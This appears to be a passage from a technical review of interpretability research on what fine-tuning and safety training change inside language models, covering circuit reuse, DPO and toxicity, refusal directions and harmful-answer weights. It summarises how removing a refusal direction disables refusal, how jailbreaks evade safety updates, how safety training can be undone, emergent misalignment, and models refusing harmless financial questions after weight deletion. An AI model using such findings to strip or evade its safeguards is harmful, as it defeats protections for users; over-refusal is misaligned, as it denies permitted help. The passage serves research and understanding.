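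In the table, Llama scores 0.77 with only Goat's heads, nearly matching Goat, even though it has its original weights from before any arithmetic training. So the additional heads were already useful for tracking boxes in the base model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama also has heads that work against the right answer, and that averaging them out removes the interference. If so, training may have improved Goat partly by weakening the heads that interfere, rather than by strengthening the ones that help.

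The team also tested which step had improved by copying the output of particular heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama as it processed the same prompt. The position transmitters' output helped substantially, and the value fetchers' output was enough to bring Llama up to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. These results are good evidence that the models share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the value fetchers themselves improved, because their output already contains the result of every earlier step in the fine-tuned model.

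"Enhances existing mechanisms" therefore seems a fair description of how the models solve the task. They all find a position, pass it on and fetch the object there, and the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones in their group. The phrase fits the set of heads involved less well. Prakash and colleagues took their result as a hopeful sign that developers could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour by building safe base models. The same reasoning is less reassuring if pretraining has already produced something harmful for fine-tuning to enhance.

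### A wrapper around an old ability

It is hard to say what fine-tuning added to Llama-7B, because nobody has a full list of what the model could do before. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by building small transformers whose abilities they chose. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. They trained others in the ordinary way on strings generated from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building strings with some random choices.

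In their main task, Counter, a model that can count one letter in a string has to learn to count another. Say it can count the letter a, and fine-tuning teaches it to count b. In the fine-tuning data, there is always the same difference between the two:

$$\text{count}(b) - \text{count}(a) = q$$

The model now has two ways to succeed. It can learn to count b's, or it can use a shortcut: keep counting a's and add $q$. The string "abcabb" has two a's and three b's, so with $q = 1$ the shortcut correctly gives 2 + 1 = 3. The string "abbbcb" breaks the pattern because it has one a and four b's, so the shortcut gives 2 instead of 4.

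Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, here with $g(n) = n + q$. They call an old ability strongly relevant if some $g$ gives right answers on the whole task, and weakly relevant if $g$ gives them only on the fine-tuning examples. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's. For continuing a film review in the same spirit, recognising the reviewer's sentiment would be strongly relevant. Spotting negative words would be only weakly relevant, since a reviewer may call a film "not bad".

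For the grammar-trained models, the researchers varied how many of the counting examples in pretraining were about b. When only one in a thousand was, the fine-tuned model mostly did well only on strings that fitted the pattern, which suggests that it had learned the shortcut. When b had been common, the model learned to count it properly, even if up to 80% of the fine-tuning examples allowed the shortcut. So the model tended to build on whichever relevant ability it had gained in pretraining.

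To test whether the model kept its old ability to count a's after fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve that counting. When the model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model correspondingly worse at the new task. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning had added a small, localised wrapper around the old ability. Simple probes could also still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, and in the compiled models the attention heads still attended to a.

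They also fine-tuned models back to their old task and measured how many training steps recovery took. Models that had a strongly relevant ability recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Recovery took about 3,000 steps in the wrapper case, while a control model that had never learned to count needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Prior training therefore saved steps, but only modestly for wrappers, and the pruning result is stronger evidence than this test.

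Jain and colleagues repeated the recovery test on small language models that write children's stories. They first trained the models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. When they trained the models to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of the stories had one after 30 steps, compared with 31% for a control model pretrained without twists. However, some of the fine-tuned models had never really stopped, and still put a twist in as many as 69% of their stories when the retraining began. The fairest comparison is between the control and the models fine-tuned with the method that had cut twists to 12%, because both started at that level. Those models relearned faster than the control, reaching 44% or 56% after 30 steps.

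Several conditions limit the result. Jain and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned at learning rates well below that of pretraining, a tenth and a hundredth of it in the main experiments. At the higher of these rates, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation, and probes recovered less of the old information. The models were tiny, and the researchers had planted the constant difference that made a shortcut possible. Most importantly, the model in every experiment already had a relevant ability that fine-tuning could wrap. The experiments show what training tends to do when such an ability exists, and Jain and colleagues thought this tendency would make safety training easy to undo. But the experiments can't show how often real tasks meet that condition.

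### Amplification on a task the model already does well

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on a task whose circuit earlier researchers had mapped in detail. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice and make the "name mover" heads ignore it, so the name movers copy "Rebecca" to the output. The circuit also includes "negative name movers", which make the right name less likely, and backup heads for the name movers.

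Performance, measured as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit again at each stage. It grew slightly, from 1.92% of the model after one pass to 2.68% after a hundred, but the added heads contributed very little. After a hundred passes, the original heads alone scored within 0.41 points of the full new circuit.

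They call this amplification, and they found no new kind of step in the computation. The original heads had stronger effects, a few other heads took on the same functions, and some backup heads became regular name movers. Amplification in this experiment strengthened the whole circuit, including the negative name movers, which work against the right answer and so seem unhelpful for the task.

The team also fine-tuned the model on corrupted data that rewarded wrong answers. In one version, the sentence ended with "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the score difference had fallen to −11.06. Most of the change was again inside the original circuit, but some heads had reversed their function. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it. Retraining the model on clean data returned the heads to their old roles. A second task, on comparing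 numbers, gave similar results.

In the corrupted runs, the model reused its components, and arguably the division of labour between them, to produce the opposite output. So even if fine-tuning reuses a circuit, the circuit may not keep doing what it did before.

### New connections for tasks the model does badly

GPT-2 gets about 98% of the two-name sentences right before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that such tasks almost guarantee a finding of reuse, because the model has hardly anything left to learn. They instead chose arithmetic tasks on which the base model did poorly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of their main model, Pythia-1.4B, from between 10% and 47% to between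 about 70% and 99%.

Their method scores every connection between components, called an edge, and keeps the top 5% as the circuit. Most of the components in a circuit stayed the same through fine-tuning, but the edges changed two to three times as much as the components did. The new components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had formed new circuits. They found the same pattern with LoRA, two other parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning, and in models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights.

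Edges probably change more than components partly because of how they are counted. Each component has many possible connections, so replacing one changes several edges, and weak edges near a fixed cutoff can enter or leave the circuit even when little in the model has changed. Still, the changed edges do seem to indicate which layers matter for fine-tuning. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave it to five random layers.

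It is also unclear what the "old circuit" is for a task that the base model usually gets wrong. The researchers test a circuit by how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour, including its mistakes. A circuit that passes this test in Pythia before fine-tuning may therefore produce plausible wrong numbers, in which case it would make sense for training to replace its connections.

The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Both groups found that most components persist. Prakash and colleagues tested what each group of heads does and found that it did the same job after fine-tuning, on a task the model mostly did correctly beforehand. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the connections between components, on tasks the model mostly failed before fine-tuning, and found large changes. Neither ran the other's test, and a model can easily keep its old components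 but connect them differently. This would also fit the rank-4 update to GPT-3, which had a strong effect in directions where the pretrained matrix had almost none.

Circuit comparisons in general are less reliable than they look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. On a multiple-choice task about colours, deleting the circuit cut accuracy from above 90% to about 30%, but deleting the same number of random components cut it to between 38% and 63%. With smaller circuits, random deletion did just as much damage. The circuit for indirect object identification was important for most of pretraining, with necessity scores of 50% to 70%, but these fell to between 9% and 13% after a short final stage on more carefully chosen text. Further training can evidently make a circuit less important even for a task the model already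 does, the opposite of what happened in GPT-2 small.

### Does reasoning training teach anything new?

Since late 2024, the most important fine-tuning has probably been the kind that produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers mostly make these models with either reinforcement learning or distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning.

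These models typically backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behavior in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same reasoning texts through the base and distilled models and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these points to get a direction.

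When Ward and colleagues added the direction from the base model to the distilled model's residual stream, the distilled model backtracked, and the direction worked about as well as the distilled model's own. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical. But neither made the base model backtrack. The base model already represented something that tends to precede a backtrack, and distillation taught the model to act on it. They also showed that the direction doesn't simply raise the score of the word "wait".

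This is a clear example of an old representation being put to a new use, but it only partly explains backtracking. The direction is present in much text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. The study covers only one model, and Ward and colleagues treat it mainly as an existence proof.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure how much of the improvement they could get from the base model alone. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model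 processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add.

The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for the four models produced by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the four distilled ones, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The cleanest comparison is between models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with nearly the same scores. The table shows how much of the gap the hybrid closed in each case.

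| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, and that distillation also teaches new steps. In the models from reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and it did worse than the base model when the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size. These results suggest that the vectors aren't simply leaking the reasoning model's answers to the base model. The figures for distillation are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the base model lacks these steps or that the method failed to find the right vectors, as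 the researchers acknowledge.

Both studies include the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, and their results are consistent. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered essentially nothing for that model. Ward and colleagues had found a backtracking direction in its base model that had an effect only after distillation. If much of what distillation adds is new connections from old representations to new behaviour, we shouldn't expect steering the base model along its own directions to work.

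Later studies of reinforcement learning mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained one shared dictionary of features on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Adding the relevant features to the base model recovered about 80% of the gain from training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models on tic-tac-toe and found that they held the same amount of information about game concepts, but different features came to dominate. The models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt, not by forming more abstract ideas about the game, at least among the seven ideas the paper tested for. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model's circuits than supervised fine-tuning does.

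*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest case that fine-tuning adds new mechanisms. They compared circuits before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation added many attention heads to the circuit, most of which stayed. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, added fewer heads, which joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. But even after distillation, about two thirds of the base model's heads and all of its MLP layers were still active.

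The researchers' evidence that the additional heads matter is mixed. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, switching off some of these heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 30.0% to 26.6%. The contest has 30 problems, so this is a difference of about one problem. In the version with 7 billion weights, switching them off raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. After supervised fine-tuning, removing about ten of the new heads pushed most scores close to zero. But in the small distilled model, removing heads that the researchers had picked out for trivia questions also brought every score to zero, so such a collapse may only show that the model is fragile.

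When Park and colleagues used GRPO on Llama-3.2, which is weaker at mathematics than the Qwen model they had started with, training involved many more attention heads than it had with Qwen, spread over the early and middle layers. They hypothesize that Llama had no compact circuit to strengthen, so training had to build up skills more broadly. This is what we would expect if reuse depends on what the base model can already do.

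### When does reuse hold?

The base model's competence at a task seems to be the best predictor of how much fine-tuning reuses its existing circuits. In GPT-2 small, which was nearly perfect at indirect object identification, the original heads provided almost all of the later gain. In Llama-7B, which got two thirds of the box questions right, they provided a little under half of the gain. In Pythia-1.4B, which failed most arithmetic problems, the circuit's connections changed heavily. This ordering is only suggestive, because the three studies used different models and drew the boundaries of a circuit in different ways. It matches the pattern for rank, where tasks further from the pretraining data seemed to need larger updates.

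The form of training also matters, since the versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same starting point and similar final scores. Venhoff and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces at least occasionally, so it tends to work with existing abilities. Imitation can train the model on text it would never have written, and the model may have to change more to produce it. The learning rate matters too, as Jain and colleagues' wrappers were most distinct when it was low.

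The claim that fine-tuned models reuse components is weak on its own, because standard fine-tuning can't add a head or a layer. Any "new" head is an old one that has begun to contribute to a task. The more informative questions are whether a component does the same job as before and takes its input from the same places. Fine-tuning often preserves representations, as it did with the backtracking direction, while changing their effects on behaviour.

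Even when fine-tuning reuses existing circuits, it can also affect tasks it didn't target. Fine-tuning on arithmetic made Goat and FLoat better at tracking boxes, presumably because the two tasks share some mechanisms. Fine-tuning the grammar-trained models to count one letter made them stop giving the right count for another, even though they still computed it internally.

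## What does safety training change inside a model?

Developers use safety training to stop a model from doing things it learned in pretraining, such as insulting people or helping with crimes. The training might remove these abilities, or leave them in place and change when the model uses them. Lee and colleagues studied this in a simple case, GPT-2 medium's tendency to write abuse.

### Training GPT-2 not to swear

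Lee and colleagues searched the MLP layers of GPT-2 medium for value vectors that point the same way as their toxicity probe, a single direction in the model's last layer. From the model's 98,304 key-value pairs (4,096 in each of 24 layers), they took the 128 whose values were closest to the probe. Multiplying a value vector by the vector for each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens it makes more likely, and several of the 128 favoured a recognisable kind of abuse. One made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely, and another did the same for swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Subtracting the swearing vector alone from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.453 to 0.305.

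They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$). For each pair, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original did. Once the gap is wide, the loss hardly changes, so further training has little effect on the model.

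The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation, which the researchers produced by shifting GPT-2's activations towards the probe direction. They made 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

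Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But the toxic key-value pairs activated less strongly. Lee and colleagues explain this with an offset, a vector that the trained model's earlier layers add to the residual stream. The offset moves the stream away from the regions where the toxic keys respond.

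Suppose a toxic key is $(1, 0)$ and the stream that reaches it is $(0.5, 2)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the pair activates. If the earlier layers now add an offset of $(-0.8, 0)$, the stream becomes $(-0.3, 2)$ and the dot product falls to $-0.3$. The pair then barely activates, even though its key and value have not changed.

To find the source of the offset, the researchers compared it with the small shifts in the value vectors of earlier layers. Surprisingly, most of those shifts pointed in the opposite direction. They can still produce the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive pair a slightly negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a shift against the offset by a negative number gives a small push along it. If a typical value vector moved by $-0.01$ times the offset and had an activation of $-0.1$, it would supply a thousandth of the offset, and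 a thousand such vectors would supply all of it. There are more than 70,000 value vectors before layer 19, the layer that contains the swearing vector.

On this account, DPO bypasses the toxic vectors and leaves them intact. Toxicity rose back to 0.458 when the researchers made a few of the toxic pairs easier to activate, which is good evidence that the vectors still worked. To Lee and colleagues, DPO's change looked different from the localised wrappers in the letter-counting experiments. They suspect that DPO makes small changes across many parts of the model because its comparison with the original model discourages a large change to any single part.

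### Are the toxic vectors the main route?

If DPO works mainly by silencing the toxic vectors, then silencing them by hand should produce most of the same reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using the same training pairs on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each pretrained model, they took the 256 neurons (their word for key-value pairs) closest to the toxicity direction, set their activations to the average values they had after DPO, and left everything else unchanged.

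This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in the other two models. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
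| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, based on the four groups of neurons in the last column. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points along the toxic direction. The vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and the activation can be positive or slightly negative, which gives the four groups. DPO tended to lower the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raise those of neurons that point away. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. In GPT-2, these make up 7% of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell.

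The last column makes this explanation look slightly better than it is. Yang and colleagues grouped only the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO, which were between 52% and 58% of all neurons. DPO increased the contribution of the rest. Copying only the helpful changes should therefore work well, and in two of the models it works better than DPO itself.

A second test avoids this problem because it uses nothing from the trained model. The researchers took the 55% of neurons most strongly aligned with the toxic direction, positively or negatively, and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1% of its size, whichever reduces toxicity. The output matched real Wikipedia text slightly less well, but toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, so a very small change across most of the network is enough to match DPO's effect.

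The weights move very little and the toxic vectors survive, but silencing those vectors explains only a minority of the effect. The change is small in size and moves activations largely along one direction, but it involves nearly every neuron. Both studies share a weakness, which is that the rejected responses came from pushing GPT-2 along the probe direction, so it isn't surprising that training on them moved the model back along the same direction. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, many neurons fell into different groups depending on the direction.

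### An update that acts on unsafe requests

Swearing is easy to recognise from single words, but whether a request is dangerous usually depends on how its parts combine. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) models this with an artificial language. (The team overlaps with the one behind the wrapper experiments.) Each request consists of an operator, the task, and an operand, the thing to perform it on. Designing a bomb is unsafe, while designing a bicycle or telling the history of bombs is fine, so neither the operator nor the operand alone determines whether a request is safe.

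In the synthetic data, an operand is a string from a probabilistic grammar, and an operator replaces each symbol in it with another according to a fixed table. Strings come from two kinds of branches in the grammar, and the same operator can be safe for one kind and unsafe for the other. The researchers pretrained small transformers on this data and taught them to apply the operators. They then safety-trained the models to answer unsafe combinations of operator and string with a "null" token, which stands for a refusal.

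They compared supervised safety fine-tuning, unlearning and DPO (described above). Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Unlearning does the same and also directly lowers the probability of the unwanted response.

Supervised training, DPO and unlearning all made the model's activations separate into two clusters, one for safe and one for unsafe requests, mostly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters further than supervised training did. The unsafe cluster also became stretched along one dominant direction, which accounted for about 62% of its spread by one measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

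To see what drove the clusters apart, the team examined the weight update $\Delta W$ in the first matrix of the late MLP layers. Their main result concerns null spaces. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_1)$. It ignores the second coordinate, so its null space is the line of vectors $(0, c)$. The result is about the null space of the transposed matrix, $W^\top$, which contains every vector perpendicular to all of $W$'s possible outputs. Since those outputs lie along $(1, 1)$, this null space is the line through $(1, -1)$. Now add the update

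$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(3, 0)$ still gives $(3, 3)$. The input $(3, 1)$ also used to give $(3, 3)$, but now gives $(4, 2)$. The old matrix could not produce the difference, $(1, -1)$, from any input. If the second coordinate represents danger, the update leaves the outputs for safe inputs unchanged and moves the outputs for dangerous ones in a new direction.

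Jain and colleagues found roughly this in their trained models. The outputs of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in the null space of the old $W^\top$. $\Delta W$ responded strongly to unsafe requests and almost not at all to safe ones. When the team scaled the update gradually from zero to full strength, behaviour changed mainly on unsafe requests. Scaling it beyond full strength made the models with supervised safety training more robust without hurting their performance on safe requests.

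The null space result needs a baseline, because the first matrix of an MLP layer usually turns its input into a vector several times wider. The old matrix's outputs span only a minority of the dimensions in that wider space, so even a random update would lie largely in the null space. The researchers also measured updates from ordinary instruction fine-tuning, which lay in the null space much less. This comparison and the selective response to unsafe requests are the stronger part of the evidence.

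The same account may also explain jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In the synthetic models, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ hardly responded to them.

The team also compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. Safe and unsafe instructions again formed separate clusters, and the weight changes looked similar. However, the chat versions had instruction training as well as safety training, so these comparisons can't show which produced the change.

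The synthetic models are unusual in that they seem to have had no refusals to build on before safety training. The training therefore had to create the behaviour, so it is natural that the update added something new. Real base models, by contrast, have been trained on a great deal of text in which people decline requests.

### Refusal along one direction, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction in the residual stream. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and they refused even harmless ones when the researchers added it.

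The refusal direction also exists in base models, so safety training doesn't seem to have created it. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a refusal vector from the chat model also worked in the base model. Reuse here means strengthening a direction the model already has.

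Some of a base model's apparent tendency to refuse may come from imitating chatbots that another company had already safety-trained, rather than from ordinary human text. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chatbot transcripts, including refusals, have spread across the web, and newer base models have been trained on them. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data is older, did not fit the pattern that Kissane and colleagues saw in the other two models.

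Later studies found differences between kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model refuses in the same way when a request is dangerous, is too vague to answer, is beyond the model's abilities, or treats the model as a person. They computed a refusal direction from each of 11 sets of such requests in three chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled directions for vague or impossible requests.

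Those cosine similarities are typically near 0.5, which is weak evidence either for a shared mechanism or for separate ones. Each direction runs from the average activation on some benign requests to the average on one kind of refused request, and all but one of the 11 directions start from the same benign average. If that benign average and two refused averages are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, whatever the requests were about.

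When Joad and colleagues strengthened each direction, almost all of them had the same overall effect. As a direction's strength rose, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until it refused nearly everything. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One derived from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

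The researchers then broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or two. The shared features would explain the common effect, and the specialised ones the differences in style. But the overlap is limited. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, impossible or aimed at a person.

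Joad and colleagues also describe work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that can each control refusal and together form a cone. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of some vectors in which no weight is negative. With two vectors it is a wedge, and with three it resembles an endless pyramid. If a cone of directions controls refusal, the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that would have worked.

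In another revision, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode a request's harmfulness and their own refusal in different directions. This is plausible because a model can recognise a dangerous request and still answer it, or refuse a harmless one by mistake. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a compatible sequence, in which early layers detect that a prompt is harmful and a small set of neurons in the final layer then determines whether the model answers or refuses.

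### Which weights does a harmful answer need?

Most of this research concerns how a model withholds harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead studied what a model needs in order to produce them. Wei and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that the weights contributing to safety behaviour make up less than 3% of a model.

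Orgad and colleagues collected harmful requests with harmful answers, and gave each weight $w$ a score,

$$I = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by about $-I$. If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is $-3$, then $I = -0.06$, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.06. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the harmful answer. The researchers set aside any weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and deleted the rest of the top scorers.

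Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer under several kinds of jailbreak. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices did not have this effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, partly because they had become more cautious and more often refused harmless questions, such as ones about money. More frequent refusal explains only part of the drop in harmful answers, because a model that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

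The same weights also contributed to different kinds of harmful output. When the researchers deleted the weights they had identified using requests for malware, the models also produced less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, although these requests had nothing obvious in common. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Further training restored much of the harmful ability, so the knowledge behind it had survived the deletion.

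Orgad and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who found DPO's effect spread over most of the network, because the two groups measured different things. Training can suppress a behaviour through very many small changes even when that behaviour depends on a few essential weights. Orgad and colleagues also claim only that the weights they found are necessary, and a model reduced to those weights alone produces nothing coherent.

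One of their results suggests that safety training changes a model's ability to produce harmful answers rather than merely covering it up. The researchers could reduce harmful answers without losing general ability in chat models, but generally not in base models. They followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through its stages of training. Up to the end of supervised fine-tuning, most of the separation between harmful answers and general ability came from refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, they could weaken harmful answers even in a model that didn't refuse. They infer that safety training gathers the machinery for harmful answers into fewer, more separate weights, which they call "mechanistic compression". The checkpoints differ in both the amount and kind of training, and the researchers acknowledge that the two effects are hard to disentangle. Still, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction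 training but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation when it didn't refuse.

### Switches and traits

The evidence suggests that the refusal direction controls whether a model refuses, rather than a general trait such as kindness or caution. A general trait should also affect how a model gives advice, tells a story or answers a question about cooking. Arditi and colleagues found that answers to harmless prompts stayed almost the same when the direction was removed. The update in Jain and colleagues' synthetic models also had almost no effect on safe requests.

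A switch can still cause spillover near its boundary, as it did when Orgad and colleagues' models began to refuse harmless financial questions. Toxicity in GPT-2 is harder to classify. An offset along a toxic direction could change the model's tone on every subject, but Lee and colleagues tested only how it responds to prompts that provoke abuse and how well it predicts Wikipedia text.

Changing a model's traits can also flip a switch such as refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that moving a model towards a "compliant" persona changes its general manner and also suppresses refusal, through an effect in the late layers. But suppressing refusal need not change the model's traits. A model that has merely stopped refusing should give harmful answers to people who ask for them and still give good answers to everyone else.

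Emergent misalignment differs from compliance with harmful requests because the model gives harmful answers to people who didn't ask for them. Orgad and colleagues tested whether both depend on the same weights. Deleting the weights for harmful answers on request before fine-tuning a model on bad advice did not reduce emergent misalignment. In an earlier abstract of their paper, under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, they had said that the compression of those weights "explains emergent misalignment", but they dropped this claim in the revised paper.

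The researchers used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports to identify a different small set of weights that did affect misalignment. When they deleted these weights from the original model before fine-tuning it, the model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. They had chosen the number of weights to delete by what worked best on the same kind of advice, so the tests across kinds are more convincing. In most of those tests, deleting weights found with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

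## Does a small change to existing mechanisms have to spread beyond its training data?

Someone who accepted these findings might have predicted that fine-tuning on narrow data would change a model's whole character. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Fine-tuning makes only a small change to a model.
2. It makes that change by reusing mechanisms that pretraining built.
3. Some of those mechanisms are broad traits, which affect the model's manner on every subject.
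4. Shifting a broad trait is the cheapest way to fit narrow data.
5. So fine-tuning on narrow data shifts the trait everywhere.

By the end of 2024, researchers had reasonable evidence that fine-tuning changes little in a model and reuses its existing mechanisms, though both claims had exceptions. Refusal looks more like a switch than a broad trait, so the evidence for broad traits came from work on other behaviors. Three papers from 2023 looked for directions with wider effects.

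### Traits that a single direction can shift

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used only two prompts to find a direction in GPT-2 XL's activations. At one layer, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings". They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without the addition.

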